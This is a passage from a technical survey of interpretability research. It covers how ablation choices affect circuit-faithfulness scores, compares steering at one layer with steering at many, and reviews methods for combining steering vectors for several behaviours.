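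A circuit's score even depends on whether we average the logit differences before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. In the real data, some single sentences scored tens of thousands of per cent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that extreme scores on single examples often come from the definition of the score rather than a fault in the circuit. That explains the outliers, but scores for the middle half of the sentences also varied widely in the IOI test, so the average hides real differences.

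The type of ablation can determine which circuit is correct. One of the small compiled Tracr models outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". An edge from its input to an attention head supplies only token positions, which are the same for every text. Resampling leaves these positions intact but zeroing destroys them, so the edge is needed only under zero ablation. An earlier benchmark had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but tested three search methods that used or approximated resampling. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for the definition and the search, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

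In language models, zero ablation similarly forces an IOI circuit to include the components that carry the information that a name comes next. Mean ablation supplies that information through the average activations, so the circuit can omit those components. The two methods test different claims, and neither is wrong.

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, try to settle the choice of ablation method by separating two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information that later layers need, while spoofing inserts misleading information, such as a name from another sentence. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average, which they find by gradient descent. For the median component on IOI, this did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resample ablation.

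By construction, no replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage, so only the size of the gap is informative. It suggests that the replacement value causes most of the damage in ordinary ablations. Treating an ablation as a dose leads to the same conclusion, because an arbitrary value can reverse or amplify a signal instead of removing it.

Hand-built circuits also look better under optimal ablation. With this method, the best IOI circuit of the same size had 29% less error than the one Wang and colleagues built by hand. With the other ablations, even smaller circuits had 84% to 85% less error than the hand-built one. Li and Janson count this difference in favour of their method because the hand-built circuits rest on a detailed understanding of the model. But their argument assumes that those circuits are nearly right, which is part of what a faithfulness score should test.

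Optimal ablation doesn't prevent compensation either. Later layers can still respond, and the search for the best constant would favour one that triggers a backup head, because that reduces the damage. The best constant for a component also depends on which other components are ablated. Li and Janson fit the constants together with the circuit, whereas *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, fits one per component in advance. A constant that works well with the rest of the model intact may work less well once hundreds of other components are ablated.

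Later studies confirm that the choice of replacement values still matters in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) looked for small circuits that complete Python documentation, replacing all other edges with values from a corrupted prompt. When tested with mean ablation instead, the circuits scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B but 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B. Scores seem to become more sensitive to the replacement values as the experimenter ablates more edges, which is a particular problem for small circuits.

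Methodological choices can also change how circuits compare. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits extracted from one range of inputs had a small advantage on that range under resample ablation. The advantage vanished under zero ablation and was not statistically significant under mean ablation, so it probably came from the resampled values. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), changing both the patching method and the way scores were averaged produced a different circuit for Llama. Of all the edges that appeared in either this circuit or the typical one, fewer than 9% appeared in both.

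### What a circuit claim should report

These problems matter most when a researcher moves from explaining a behaviour to controlling it. The components in a faithful circuit are enough to produce the behaviour under one kind of ablation, but disabling them may not stop it, because other components may also be able to produce it.

A report should therefore describe the ablation in full: the replacement value and the texts it came from, whether the edit covers edges or whole components, which token positions it covers, how the researchers averaged the score, and the spread across prompts. Repeating the main experiments with a second type of ablation is a good check. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation, then mean ablation.

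Researchers should test joint removals as well as single ones. They can't test every subset of heads, but they can remove the whole circuit, remove each group of heads with the same function, and remeasure the remaining heads with the main group missing. For GPT-2 small, the full co-ablation scan needs 284 passes over the sentences, about twice as many as single removals. The ranking of backup heads was fairly stable across ablation methods, scoring between 0.94 and 0.97 with zeros, averages, resampled outputs and random noise.

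Both patching directions are necessary because each can miss components that the other finds. Researchers should report the two sets of results separately, since averaging them would hide the disagreement that reveals an interaction.

Finally, the report should state whether the normalisation scale was free to change, and ideally give results for both cases. When Gong and colleagues froze the scale, the known backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to below zero. Freezing therefore made the backups easier to distinguish, which is useful for identifying backup heads. But it also removed a response that the model has in normal use, so the scale should be left free when the goal is to learn what the model will do after an edit.

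## Does steering at many layers work better than steering at one?

Steering at many layers usually changes a model's behaviour more than steering at one in the few tests that hold text quality about equal. How much more depends on how researchers compute the edits, and none of the studies below also holds the total strength of the edits equal.

One argument for steering at many layers is that later layers may undo a single push, which may also be why single pushes often have to be strong. Pushing again at each layer restores what the previous layer removed. Several small pushes may also disturb the computation less than one large one. Adding one vector of length 10 gives the next layer an input unlike anything in training, whereas ten vectors of length 1, added at successive layers, build up gradually, as information does in an ordinary run. This mostly helps the earlier layers, because the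 last ones still receive nearly the whole sum.

However, edits at several layers compound, and the result is hard to predict without knowing which directions the layers amplify. Researchers also usually measure every layer's steering vector in the unedited model. Once earlier layers are edited, a later layer's vector adds part of the difference that those edits have already produced, and the rest of the vector may point in the wrong direction.

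### Measuring each edit with the earlier ones in place

In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) address the measurement problem by computing the edits one layer at a time, in order. After computing the first layer's edit, they run the model again with that edit in place, compute the second layer's edit from the new activations, and continue to the last layer. In the earlier toy network, where layer 2 repeats whatever layer 1 writes, adding 1 at layer 1 already brings the total after layer 2 to the desired 2, so the second measurement shows no remaining difference and layer 2 gets no edit.

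Their method, activation transport, treats each entry of the activation vector separately and replaces its value a with

ωa + β

To find ω and β, the researchers record the entry's values on source texts (toxic ones, say) and on target texts (non-toxic ones). They sort both lists and choose the line that best maps each source value to the target value of the same rank. If the source values are 1, 2 and 3 and the target values are 2, 4 and 6, then ω = 2 and β = 0 give an exact match. A steering vector would add 2, the difference between the averages, and produce 3, 4 and 5, which have the right average but too little spread. The map is an additive edit when ω = 1 and a clamp when ω = 0.

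The sequential procedure avoids double counting only if the target activations come from the unedited model. In the formal definition, however, the target texts also pass through the earlier edits. In a linear network with additive edits, that would shift the source and target activations equally and leave the measured difference as large as before. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes the same method with the edits applied only to the source texts, as avoiding double counting requires.

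Nguyen and colleagues also compared edits measured in sequence with edits measured in the unedited model. They had two models continue 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, and repeated this ten times. The table gives the percentage of continuations that a toxicity classifier flagged, with the percentage flagged by a language model acting as judge in brackets:

| Edit | Measured | Gemma2-2B | Llama3-8B |
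|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 4.17 (13.4) | 5.80 (15.0) |
| Additive | in the unedited model | 1.12 (5.2) | 1.78 (6.6) |
| Additive | in sequence | 0.68 (3.2) | 1.21 (5.1) |
| Linear map | in the unedited model | 0.95 (5.4) | 1.87 (6.6) |
| Linear map | in sequence | 1.00 (4.1) | 1.68 (6.5) |

Measuring in sequence clearly helped the additive edits and made less difference to the linear maps. Toxicity fell further with the additive edits, which is a little surprising because correcting only for double counting should have weakened the steering. The vectors from the unedited model were probably wrong in direction as well as length. The sequential additive edits also did slightly more damage elsewhere, raising perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of how badly the model predicts it) from 14.5 to 14.9 in Gemma and from 9.4 to 9.8 in Llama.

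### Training all the edits together

Sequential measurement takes account of earlier edits but not later layers. It chooses the edit at layer 3 to make layer 3 look right, even if that makes layer 10 harder to correct. LinEAS, from Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, trains the edits at all layers together. Each edit is again a line ωa + β for every entry, and the loss is

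loss = Σ over layers of D(edited source activations, unedited target activations)

To compute D, one sorts each entry's values within each set, averages over the texts the squared differences between values of the same rank, and adds up these averages across entries. Gradient descent adjusts all the edits at once, so its update to an edit at layer 3 also depends on how that edit affects every later layer.

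LinEAS cut the toxicity of Gemma2-2B by a factor of 5.5 using only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. In Gemma2-2B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it matched or beat reinforcement-learning fine-tuning on the same data, even though the fine-tuning used the toxicity classifier from the test as its reward.

Rodríguez and colleagues argue that earlier methods generalised poorly because they fitted each layer separately. Their toxicity comparison can't show whether this is the reason, because they tested each method on the type of layer that suited it best. LinEAS edited the outputs of normalisation layers, while activation transport edited the outputs of attention layers.

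Joint training can also show which edits are unnecessary. An optional penalty pulls ω towards 1 and β towards 0, which switches an edit off, and the remaining edits can adjust to compensate. With this penalty, LinEAS reduced toxicity more than two earlier methods did, while editing 100 or even 1,000 times fewer neurons. For good multi-layer steering, being free to choose where to edit may therefore matter much more than editing everywhere.

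### Treating layers as time steps

Nguyen and colleagues take their method from control engineering, where a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative) keeps a quantity such as a room's temperature near a target. They treat the layers as successive moments in time. The error at layer k is

r(k) = average target activation − average source activation

with the earlier edits in place on the source texts. The vector they add is

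u(k) = Kp r(k) + Ki [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + Kd [r(k) − r(k−1)]

The first term corrects the current error, the second corrects error that has persisted over many layers, and the third responds to how fast the error is changing. The researchers choose the constants Kp, Ki and Kd. Ordinary steering vectors use only the first term.

To see why that may be insufficient, write e(k) for the error and approximate each layer by a linear response A(k):

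e(k+1) = A(k) [e(k) − u(k)] + w(k)

Here w(k) is whatever new difference the layer introduces. Suppose that A is always 1, every layer adds a new error of 1, and the error starts at 4. With Kp = 0.5, Ki = 0.2 and Kd = 0.3, the errors are:

| Layer | First term only | First and second terms | All three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 2.0 | −1.3 | −1.1 |
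| 8 | 2.0 | −0.8 | −1.2 |

With the first term alone, the error settles at 2, where each correction of 1 offsets the new error of 1. The second term keeps growing until the error is gone, but by then it is too large and the error overshoots. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the third term doesn't enlarge the first overshoot, and in their plots the term shrinks it considerably. In this toy network, the third term mostly delays the overshoot.

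The proofs show that the second term removes a constant error, except for any part in directions the edits can't reach. But they assume conditions that real models may not meet, for example that each layer, after the first correction, shrinks the error by at least a fixed proportion. The benefit may also need more layers than a model has. The toy network takes more than ten layers to recover from the overshoot, and the researchers' demonstration includes a randomly initialised model with 150 layers. Adding up errors from different layers also assumes that a given direction means roughly the same thing in each layer.

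In the toxicity test, PID steering reduced the share of outputs the classifier flagged as toxic to 0.51% in Gemma2-2B and 0.72% in Llama3-8B, compared with 0.68% and 1.21% for sequential additive edits. The judge's scores also favored PID steering, with 2.9% against 3.2% for Gemma and 4.4% against 5.1% for Llama. These gains are small compared with the variation between runs, since the classifier's figures for Llama are 0.72 ± 0.49% and 1.21 ± 0.41%.

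PID steering could also do better simply by making larger edits, since its second term lengthens the steering vector whenever errors at successive layers point the same way. The image results fit this explanation. When the researchers steered the image generator FLUX towards a cyberpunk or steampunk style, PID produced more of the style at medium strengths, and the images matched their original descriptions slightly less well. The researchers did not compare the methods at equal vector lengths.

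The feedback happens only while the researchers compute the vectors. They then apply the same vectors in every run, whatever the prompt. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that adjusts the edits during the run. At each layer, a small classifier estimates the probability that a token's activation comes from toxic text, and that probability sets the strength of the edit. If earlier edits have already moved the activation out of the toxic range, later edits are weaker. This limits compounding as long as the classifiers, which are trained only on unedited activations, still work on edited ones.

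### Do the directions have to agree?

Pushes at different layers can also work against each other. Two vectors of length 1 add up to length 2 if they point the same way, to 1.41 at right angles, and to 1 if their cosine similarity is −0.5. *CircuitSteer* therefore selects SAE features that fit together across layers. It links a feature at one layer to a feature at the next layer that has an SAE if

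- both are active on the same text, and
- their directions have a cosine similarity above 0.10.

The method keeps the 30 links most specific to the unwanted behaviour and builds a vector for each layer from the features they connect. In Gemma-2-2B the SAEs are at layers 6, 12, 18 and 24, so the links skip several layers.

A similarity threshold of 0.10 is higher than chance would produce in vectors with this many dimensions, but it's still weak agreement. Two vectors of length 1 with exactly that similarity have a sum of length 1.48, only slightly more than the 1.41 for two at right angles.

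The main test of this idea was to remove the alignment condition, or to reverse it so that only features with opposed directions were kept. The table shows how much steering reduced the probability of the behaviour on prompts chosen to produce it. The number in brackets is the perplexity of the steered text relative to unsteered text. "Failed" means that this ratio fell outside the accepted range of 0.01 to 1.5.

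| Features | Toxicity, Gemma | Toxicity, Llama | Sycophancy, Gemma | Sycophancy, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.075 (1.06) | 0.090 (0.12) | 0.054 (1.04) | 0.128 (1.49) |
| No condition | 0.088 (0.97) | 0.073 (0.11) | failed | 0.093 (1.34) |
| Opposed | 0.046 (0.96) | 0.024 (1.04) | failed | 0.043 (1.25) |
| Aligned, one layer only | 0.057 (0.94) | 0.090 (0.12) | failed | 0.193 (1.04) |

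Opposed features did worse than aligned ones in every column, so direction matters. The evidence that features must be selected for alignment is weaker. In Gemma, dropping this requirement ruined the text on sycophancy but reduced toxicity slightly more. With 50 target prompts per test, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in toxicity are well within the noise. The relative perplexity of 0.12 is also suspicious, because text that is eight times as predictable is often repetitive.

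In the last row, for sycophancy in Llama, steering with aligned features at a single layer reduced sycophancy more than the full multi-layer method did and hardly changed the perplexity.

A second control applied contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds the average difference in activations between two sets of texts, at the same layers as CircuitSteer. On toxicity in Gemma, CAA's best reduction was twice as large (0.232 against 0.113), but only two of its seven strength settings kept perplexity in the accepted range, while all seven of CircuitSteer's did. On sycophancy, CAA had no usable setting except zero. CircuitSteer is therefore gentler and easier to tune, though alignment may not be the cause. CircuitSteer averages many feature directions, which shortens its vector whenever they disagree, so the same setting can produce a much smaller push than in CAA, which adds the whole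 measured difference.

### What a prompt does at each layer

An instruction in the prompt also steers a model by changing its activations, and it usually leaves the text coherent. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured these changes at each layer. They compared the activations for the same response with and without an instruction in the prompt, such as one to flatter the user.

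The accumulated change at layer l is the difference between the instructed and uninstructed runs at that layer. The local change is what layer l newly adds by reading the instruction, with the previous layers' changes already in place. Isolating it means taking the instructed activations from layer l − 1, replacing those at the instruction's own tokens with uninstructed ones, running layer l, and subtracting the result from the instructed run's output at that layer.

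Some layers add almost none of the prompt's local changes except at the first few tokens of the question, and between them lie layers that add changes at more tokens. The accumulated change levels off after the last layer with a large local change. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, earlier researchers had found that single-layer steering worked best at that layer or the next one.

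The changes also vary greatly from token to token. They are large at the ends of sentences and where the response could turn towards or away from the trait, and small elsewhere. A steering vector that pushes equally at every token therefore reproduces these changes poorly.

Heyman and Vandeputte therefore trained edits in which the activation at each token determines the strength:

strength = α × max(0, w · x + b)

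Here α is a global setting, x is the activation, and w and b are learned for each layer. In the multi-layer version, all the edits were trained together to reproduce the activations of the instructed run. From layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B onwards, the edited activations matched those of the instructed run more closely than activations from a differently worded instruction for the same trait did.

Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers may also partly correct a badly placed edit. Immediately after a constant single-layer edit, the activations were further from the instructed run than with no edit, but in later layers they were closer to it. However, the distance is measured relative to the size of the prompt's effect, so growth in that effect could produce the same pattern. If the effect is 1 and the edit adds 3 in the same direction, the error is twice the effect. If the effect then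 grows to 4 while the edit stays at 3, the error is a quarter of the effect. Two example responses provide better evidence. In these, the edit was the same at every token in layer 16, but by layer 26 its effect had begun to vary between tokens much as the prompt's effect does.

### Which layers, and how strong?

The right strength for an edit depends on its layer. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests whether steering can make a model answer in a chosen language and still answer the question, using 70 questions in each of 32 languages. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a vector of length 1 was enough at early layers, where the combined score was above 80%. Later layers needed longer vectors, and length 5 worked best around layer 20. Length 5 made the text incoherent at early layers, but even strong edits did little harm at late layers.

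The researchers suggest that late layers store language in a more modular form. A simpler explanation is that the residual stream's norm grows with depth, so a vector of length 5 is a smaller fraction of it at layer 20 than at earlier layers. They did not test strengths scaled to the stream's norm, which would distinguish the two explanations. Under either one, a single strength for all layers is likely too strong for early layers or too weak for late ones. A sweep over layers at one fixed strength can also pick the wrong layer, since each layer has its own best strength.

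The choice of layer can also be unstable. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, chose layers with LayerNavigator, a tool that scores each layer by how well its activations separate examples with and without the wanted behaviour and how consistently the paired examples differ in the same direction. They then made small changes to the examples, such as synonyms and misspellings, and ran the tool again. They summarise the largest shift in the chosen layer as 17 positions, but their results include average shifts of 20 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 48-layer model.

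These are extreme cases. The largest shifts came from vectors computed with principal component analysis, and many other shifts were under five layers. The text changes were also adversarial, chosen by a search for ones that made steering fail, so ordinary typing errors should have less effect.

The tool also doesn't always choose the best layer. When Le and Le tried every layer, its choice was within one layer of the best in all the Llama-3.2-3B tests they show with clean text. In the 30-billion-parameter model, it was sometimes more than 20 layers off even before they changed anything. After the changes, the gap grew in most cases.

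Editing several layers might protect against a bad choice of layer, because at least some of the edits would be at useful layers. Le and Le edited one layer at a time, so their study doesn't test this.

### One layer against many

The fairest comparison comes from Heyman and Vandeputte, who adjusted the strength of each method until its text was equally coherent. The scores below show how strongly the responses expressed three traits (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating) on a scale to 100, at the level of coherence that prompting achieved:

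| Edit | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, same strength at every token | 57 | 50 | 49 |
| One layer, strength set by token | 67 | 75 | 61 |
| All layers, same strength at every token | 96 | 91 | 84 |
| All layers, strength set by token | 93 | 96 | 84 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 92 | 96 | 72 |

Editing all layers scored much higher than editing one layer in every model, even though the single-layer edits in two of the three models used the layer that earlier work had found most effective. The gap shrinks when the required coherence is lower. When the required coherence was 80 out of 100, the token-dependent edits in Llama-3.1-8B scored 99 whether they were applied at one layer or at all of them.

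The all-layer edits have a separate trained direction for every layer, so some of their advantage may come from having about thirty times as many trained parameters. Results on formatting instructions support this. Phi-3-mini followed 12% of the instructions with a constant edit at one layer and 62% with constant edits at all layers. But a single-layer edit whose strength varied by token reached 63%, with similar coherence. In a Mistral model, this kind of edit did about as well at one layer (63%) as at all layers (61%).

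CircuitSteer makes a looser comparison between CAA at one layer and CAA at several, using the best strength for each within the accepted range of perplexity. Steering at several layers did better in four of the five cases where both versions had a usable setting, but most of the differences were about as large as the noise. Neither version worked on sycophancy in Gemma or Llama, or on one of the toxicity tests in Gemma.

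Other comparisons are less decisive than they look. In Qwen3.5-27B, CAA at several layers reduced toxicity by 0.417 at the highest setting, while CAA at one layer reduced it by 0.209. Both used the same coefficient at each steered layer, so the multi-layer version applied more steering in total. Steering at one layer with a larger coefficient might have reduced toxicity as much.

Kunda and colleagues found that their all-layer edits beat single-layer ones in a Qwen model but did worse in a Mistral model. None of these studies compared one strong edit with many weak ones of the same combined length relative to the residual stream, so it remains unclear how much of the usual gain comes from using more layers and how much from stronger steering overall.

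## Can steering vectors for different behaviours be combined?

Researchers can combine steering vectors for different behaviours, but each behaviour usually comes out weaker than it would alone, or the text gets worse. The best results so far come from learning how strongly to apply each vector while the others are present.

The simplest combination adds two vectors at the same layer:

x → x + a u + b v

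Here u and v are directions of length 1, for example for a formal tone and a short answer, and a and b are their strengths. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) used such a sum as a baseline in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, with one vector per behaviour, each added at layer 10 with a multiplier of 3.

### Overlap, length and later layers

Suppose u (formality) and v (brevity) are unit vectors 60 degrees apart, so their dot product is 0.5. Adding 4u moves the stream by 4 along u and by 2 along v, so steering for formality also steers for brevity at half the strength. Adding 4u and 4v together moves the stream by 6 along each direction, 50% more than intended. At 120 degrees, each vector partly cancels the other, and adding both moves the stream by only 2 along each direction.

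A common remedy is orthogonalisation, which removes from v the part that lies along u. Adding the modified v no longer affects formality, but adding u still affects brevity, so the stream moves by 4 along u and 5 along v. In this example, lowering both strengths to 2.67 works better because it moves the stream by 4 along each.

Overlaps of this size occur in practice. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured a cosine similarity of 0.46 between the vectors for a casual and an empathetic tone at layer 14 of one model, and −0.45 between those for a concise and an expert tone. The vectors also differed in length, and which one was longest varied by layer, so one trait can dominate the sum unless the vectors are rescaled.

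Even when steering vectors don't overlap, their sum gets longer as more are added. Four perpendicular vectors of length 4 add up to a vector of length 8. Normalisation then shrinks everything else in the residual stream, and later layers receive an input further from anything in training. Averaging the four vectors keeps the result short, but gives each behaviour only a quarter of its intended strength.

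Vectors that are perpendicular where they are added can also interfere in later layers. Suppose the vectors for formality and brevity are perpendicular, and let p and q be the amounts of each in the residual stream, both starting at 0. Suppose also that a later neuron outputs p + q − 5 when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and that its output is subtracted from q. Adding 4 to either p or q alone leaves the neuron's output at 0. Adding 4 to both raises the output to 3, which reduces q from 4 to 1.

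Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter property, representational independence. Roughly, two directions have it if changing the activations along one leaves the amount along the other unchanged, including at later layers. Perpendicular directions can fail this test, because a later layer may use the amount along one to change the amount along the other. Directions that pass when changed one at a time may still interfere when changed together. The directions in the toy example would pass, since neither push alone affects the other coordinate.

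### One layer or separate layers

Putting each vector at its own layer might reduce the interference. *SYNC* (Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) summarises an early test in which van der Weij and colleagues (2024) merged vectors at a single layer in eight ways. All eight steered less reliably than the individual vectors, and adding the vectors at separate layers worked better.

A later comparison is less favourable to separate layers. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) steered two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, towards pairs of writing styles, such as rhetorical questions and a formal tone. Language models rated the strength of each style and the coherence of the text, each out of 100. Styles steered one at a time scored about 76 in Qwen and 72 in Llama.

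| Combination | Style, Qwen | Coherence, Qwen | Style, Llama | Coherence, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised and summed | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Separate layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Average of the tuned vectors | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

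Every method weakened the styles, and the first three damaged the text badly. The combined vectors were probably too strong. The researchers had tuned each vector separately, choosing the strength that expressed the style most while keeping coherence at 75 or above. Applying two vectors together at those strengths can easily make the text incoherent. The unit-vector averages pushed activations toward each style by only about the length of a typical steering vector, whereas the tuned strengths could be several times that.

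The table shows little about the effect of using separate layers, because those layers were at most four apart and sometimes adjacent. The orthogonalised sum and the tuned average also used separate layers whenever the two styles had different best layers, so the first three rows include some of the same edits. When four styles were combined on summaries and emails, most methods no longer expressed the styles at all.

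Wicaksana and colleagues found a clearer advantage for separate layers. They steered two models of similar size towards three or four traits at once and measured how fast each trait's score rose with the steering strength. In one test on Llama, this slope averaged 0.016 over four traits for a merged vector, 0.096 for vectors at fixed separate layers and 0.225 for their own method, which picks a layer for each vector at every token. But the merged vector was an average, so it included each trait's vector at only a quarter of its full strength.

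Their method also adds the averaged vector at every layer while the model reads the prompt. When they tested the two parts separately, steering the prompt accounted for most of the improvement. Picking the layer at each token raised the slope significantly in only one of the four combinations of model and vector type.

### Each attribute at its best layer

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) chose the layers more carefully in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, testing each vector alone at four depths and five strengths in four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. A vector for the output language worked best early in the network, and one for conciseness worked best nearer the middle. So in Llama-3.1-8B, they added the language vector at layer 6 with strength 4 and the conciseness vector at layer 14 with strength 6.

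The combination's score was the harmonic mean of three numbers: the share of answers in the requested language, the reduction in length and the relevance of the answers. A single low number lowers this mean considerably. If language and relevance are both at 90% but the answers are only 30% shorter, the score is 54%.

Steering for language and conciseness together generally scored below a plain instruction in the prompt, and its scores varied more across languages. The 8-billion-parameter Llama did worst. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen did best, with high scores in most languages. Even successful cases can lose fluency. In one such case from Kang and colleagues, the model had to explain in German how vaccination works and what herd immunity is. It wrote one short line with two wrong articles and didn't mention herd immunity.

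The vectors were close to perpendicular, and Kang and colleagues suggest that this may be a condition for combining them. They attribute the uneven results to a slight overlap between language and conciseness at late layers, but they added the vectors at early and middle layers, where the overlap was smaller. The interaction there depends on how the language vector has changed by the time it reaches the conciseness edit, which the angle between the two original vectors doesn't measure. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly always close to perpendicular, so this property does little to distinguish good pairs from bad ones. The study had no control with both vectors at the same layer.

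### Learning when to push

Setting each vector's strength according to the activation, which already helped with single behaviours, also helps when combining them. If a sentence is already formal, the method doesn't add the formality vector, so the other vector can be stronger.

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, built this idea into a method called MAT-Steer. It edits the attention output at one layer, replacing an activation x with

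x + G₁(x) θ₁ + G₂(x) θ₂ + …

Each θ is a learned vector for one attribute, such as truthfulness or lack of bias. Each gate G is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the activation at that token. Training moves the activations of bad answers towards those of good ones, and three penalties limit conflict:

- One keeps the gates near zero on answers that are already good.
- One favours sparse gates, so that few attributes act on the same token.
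- One pushes the vectors for different attributes towards right angles.

After the edit, the method restores the activation's original length, which prevents an excessive total norm.

MAT-Steer raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 49.9% to 61.9% on a truthfulness test, from 48.1% to 57.6% on a toxicity test and from 51.8% to 60.3% on a bias test. The best earlier steering method reached 58.6%, 54.1% and 58.1% on the same tests. In open-ended writing, GPT-4 rated MAT-Steer's answers above those of the earlier method 56% of the time.

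It is unclear how much fluency is lost. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues report a fluency score of 46.0%, the highest of the ten methods they compared. But this score measures whether an answer resembles correct reference answers more than incorrect ones, so a clumsy but correct answer can score well.

They also added the penalties one at a time on the truthfulness test. Accuracy was 53.8% without any of them. The right-angle penalty raised it by 0.6 points, the penalty on good answers by 1.7 and the sparsity penalty by 2.9. Pushing selectively therefore seems to help more than keeping the vectors at right angles, at least on this test. A separate comparison of ways to choose tokens is harder to trust, because its baseline figures are the same as those the paper reports elsewhere for a different model.

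Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, tried to reproduce MAT-Steer and found it hard to tune, and the second attribute often had little visible effect. Their own method keeps the steering directions fixed and trains only the gates, which set the strength of each direction at every layer. Much like the edits that Heyman and Vandeputte trained for single behaviours, each gate computes w · x + b from the activation x. Each layer and attribute has its own w and b. Unlike MAT-Steer's gates, these can be negative, which makes the edit push away from the attribute. Joint training adjusts all the gates together, with every edit active, to make the model predict example answers that show both attributes.

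The test combined nine languages with 14 behavioural directions in nine models. Scores are again harmonic means that usually include relevance. The last four columns give results for a language plus one behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the languages:

| Method | All pairs, nine models | Humour | Formal tone | Informal tone | Answer without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 72 | 70 | 85 | 38 | 55 |
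| Constant strength at every layer | 50 | 25 | 62 | 21 | 41 |
| Gates trained separately | 65 | 77 | 95 | 15 | 73 |
| Gates trained together | 83 | 80 | 98 | 20 | 64 |

Joint training helped greatly on average, but it lowered the score for answers without reasoning. None of the three steering methods in the table produced an informal tone as well as an instruction did. Prompting's overall average is low partly because safety-trained models refuse to follow some of the 14 directions when asked.

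Gurgurov and colleagues measured steering's effect on general knowledge rather than testing fluency directly. Two Llama models answered 70.7% of multiple-choice questions correctly without steering. Steering two attributes at constant strength reduced accuracy to 41.6%, while steering them with jointly trained gates reduced it only to 63.9%.

### Separate layers, perpendicular vectors or adaptive strength?

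The gate experiment largely rules out the angle between the vectors and the choice of layers as explanations for the rise from 50 to 83. The constant edits and both kinds of gate used the same nearly perpendicular directions and acted at every layer.

The remaining difference is in the strengths. Letting each strength depend on the activation added about 15 points, and training the gates together added another 18. Some of this gain may come from ordinary tuning, because the researchers chose the constants for each attribute alone and then used them in pairs. The same problem probably hurt the writing-style combinations. A constant is also a single number, while the gates for one attribute in Llama-3.1-8B contain about 131,000 trained numbers.

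How the joint gates avoid conflict is less certain. In Llama-3.1-8B, joint training made the gates push harder at the same time, and more often with opposite signs. Gurgurov and colleagues also report that the combined push was 79% as long as the individual pushes' lengths added together, compared with 74% for constant strengths, and they interpret this as less cancellation. But more unequal strengths could produce the whole increase. For two perpendicular pushes, the figure is 71% if they are equally long and 79% if one is three times as long as the other.

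Adaptive strength therefore has the best support, while the effect of using separate layers has not been tested on its own. A better comparison would use the same pairs of vectors and vary one choice at a time: the same layer or separate layers, original or orthogonalised vectors, constant or gated strengths. Researchers would retune the strengths for each pair in every condition and compare results at equal coherence and equal total push relative to the residual stream. Some pairs should overlap strongly, as casual and empathetic do, because orthogonalising vectors that are already perpendicular changes nothing.

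One useful control would replace the second vector with a random one of the same length, to show how much of the first behaviour's loss comes from general disturbance. Another would replace each joint gate's output with its average at that layer, which would keep the balance between attributes but remove the response to context. If the score stayed near 83, well-chosen constants would be enough to achieve it.

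## What happens when edits continue over many tokens?

A language model generates one token at a time, so someone who adds a steering vector at layer 10 usually adds it hundreds of times in a single response. Because attention carries information between tokens, these edits combine across token positions as well as layers.

### How an edit reaches later tokens

For every token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream. The match between the current token's query and another token's key sets the attention weight on that token. The head's output at token t is the weighted sum

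output(t) = Σ a(t, j) v(j)

where a(t, j) is the weight on token j, v(j) is that token's value, and j runs over all tokens up to and including t. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the software stores them instead of computing them again. This store is the key-value cache, and it has entries for every token in every layer.

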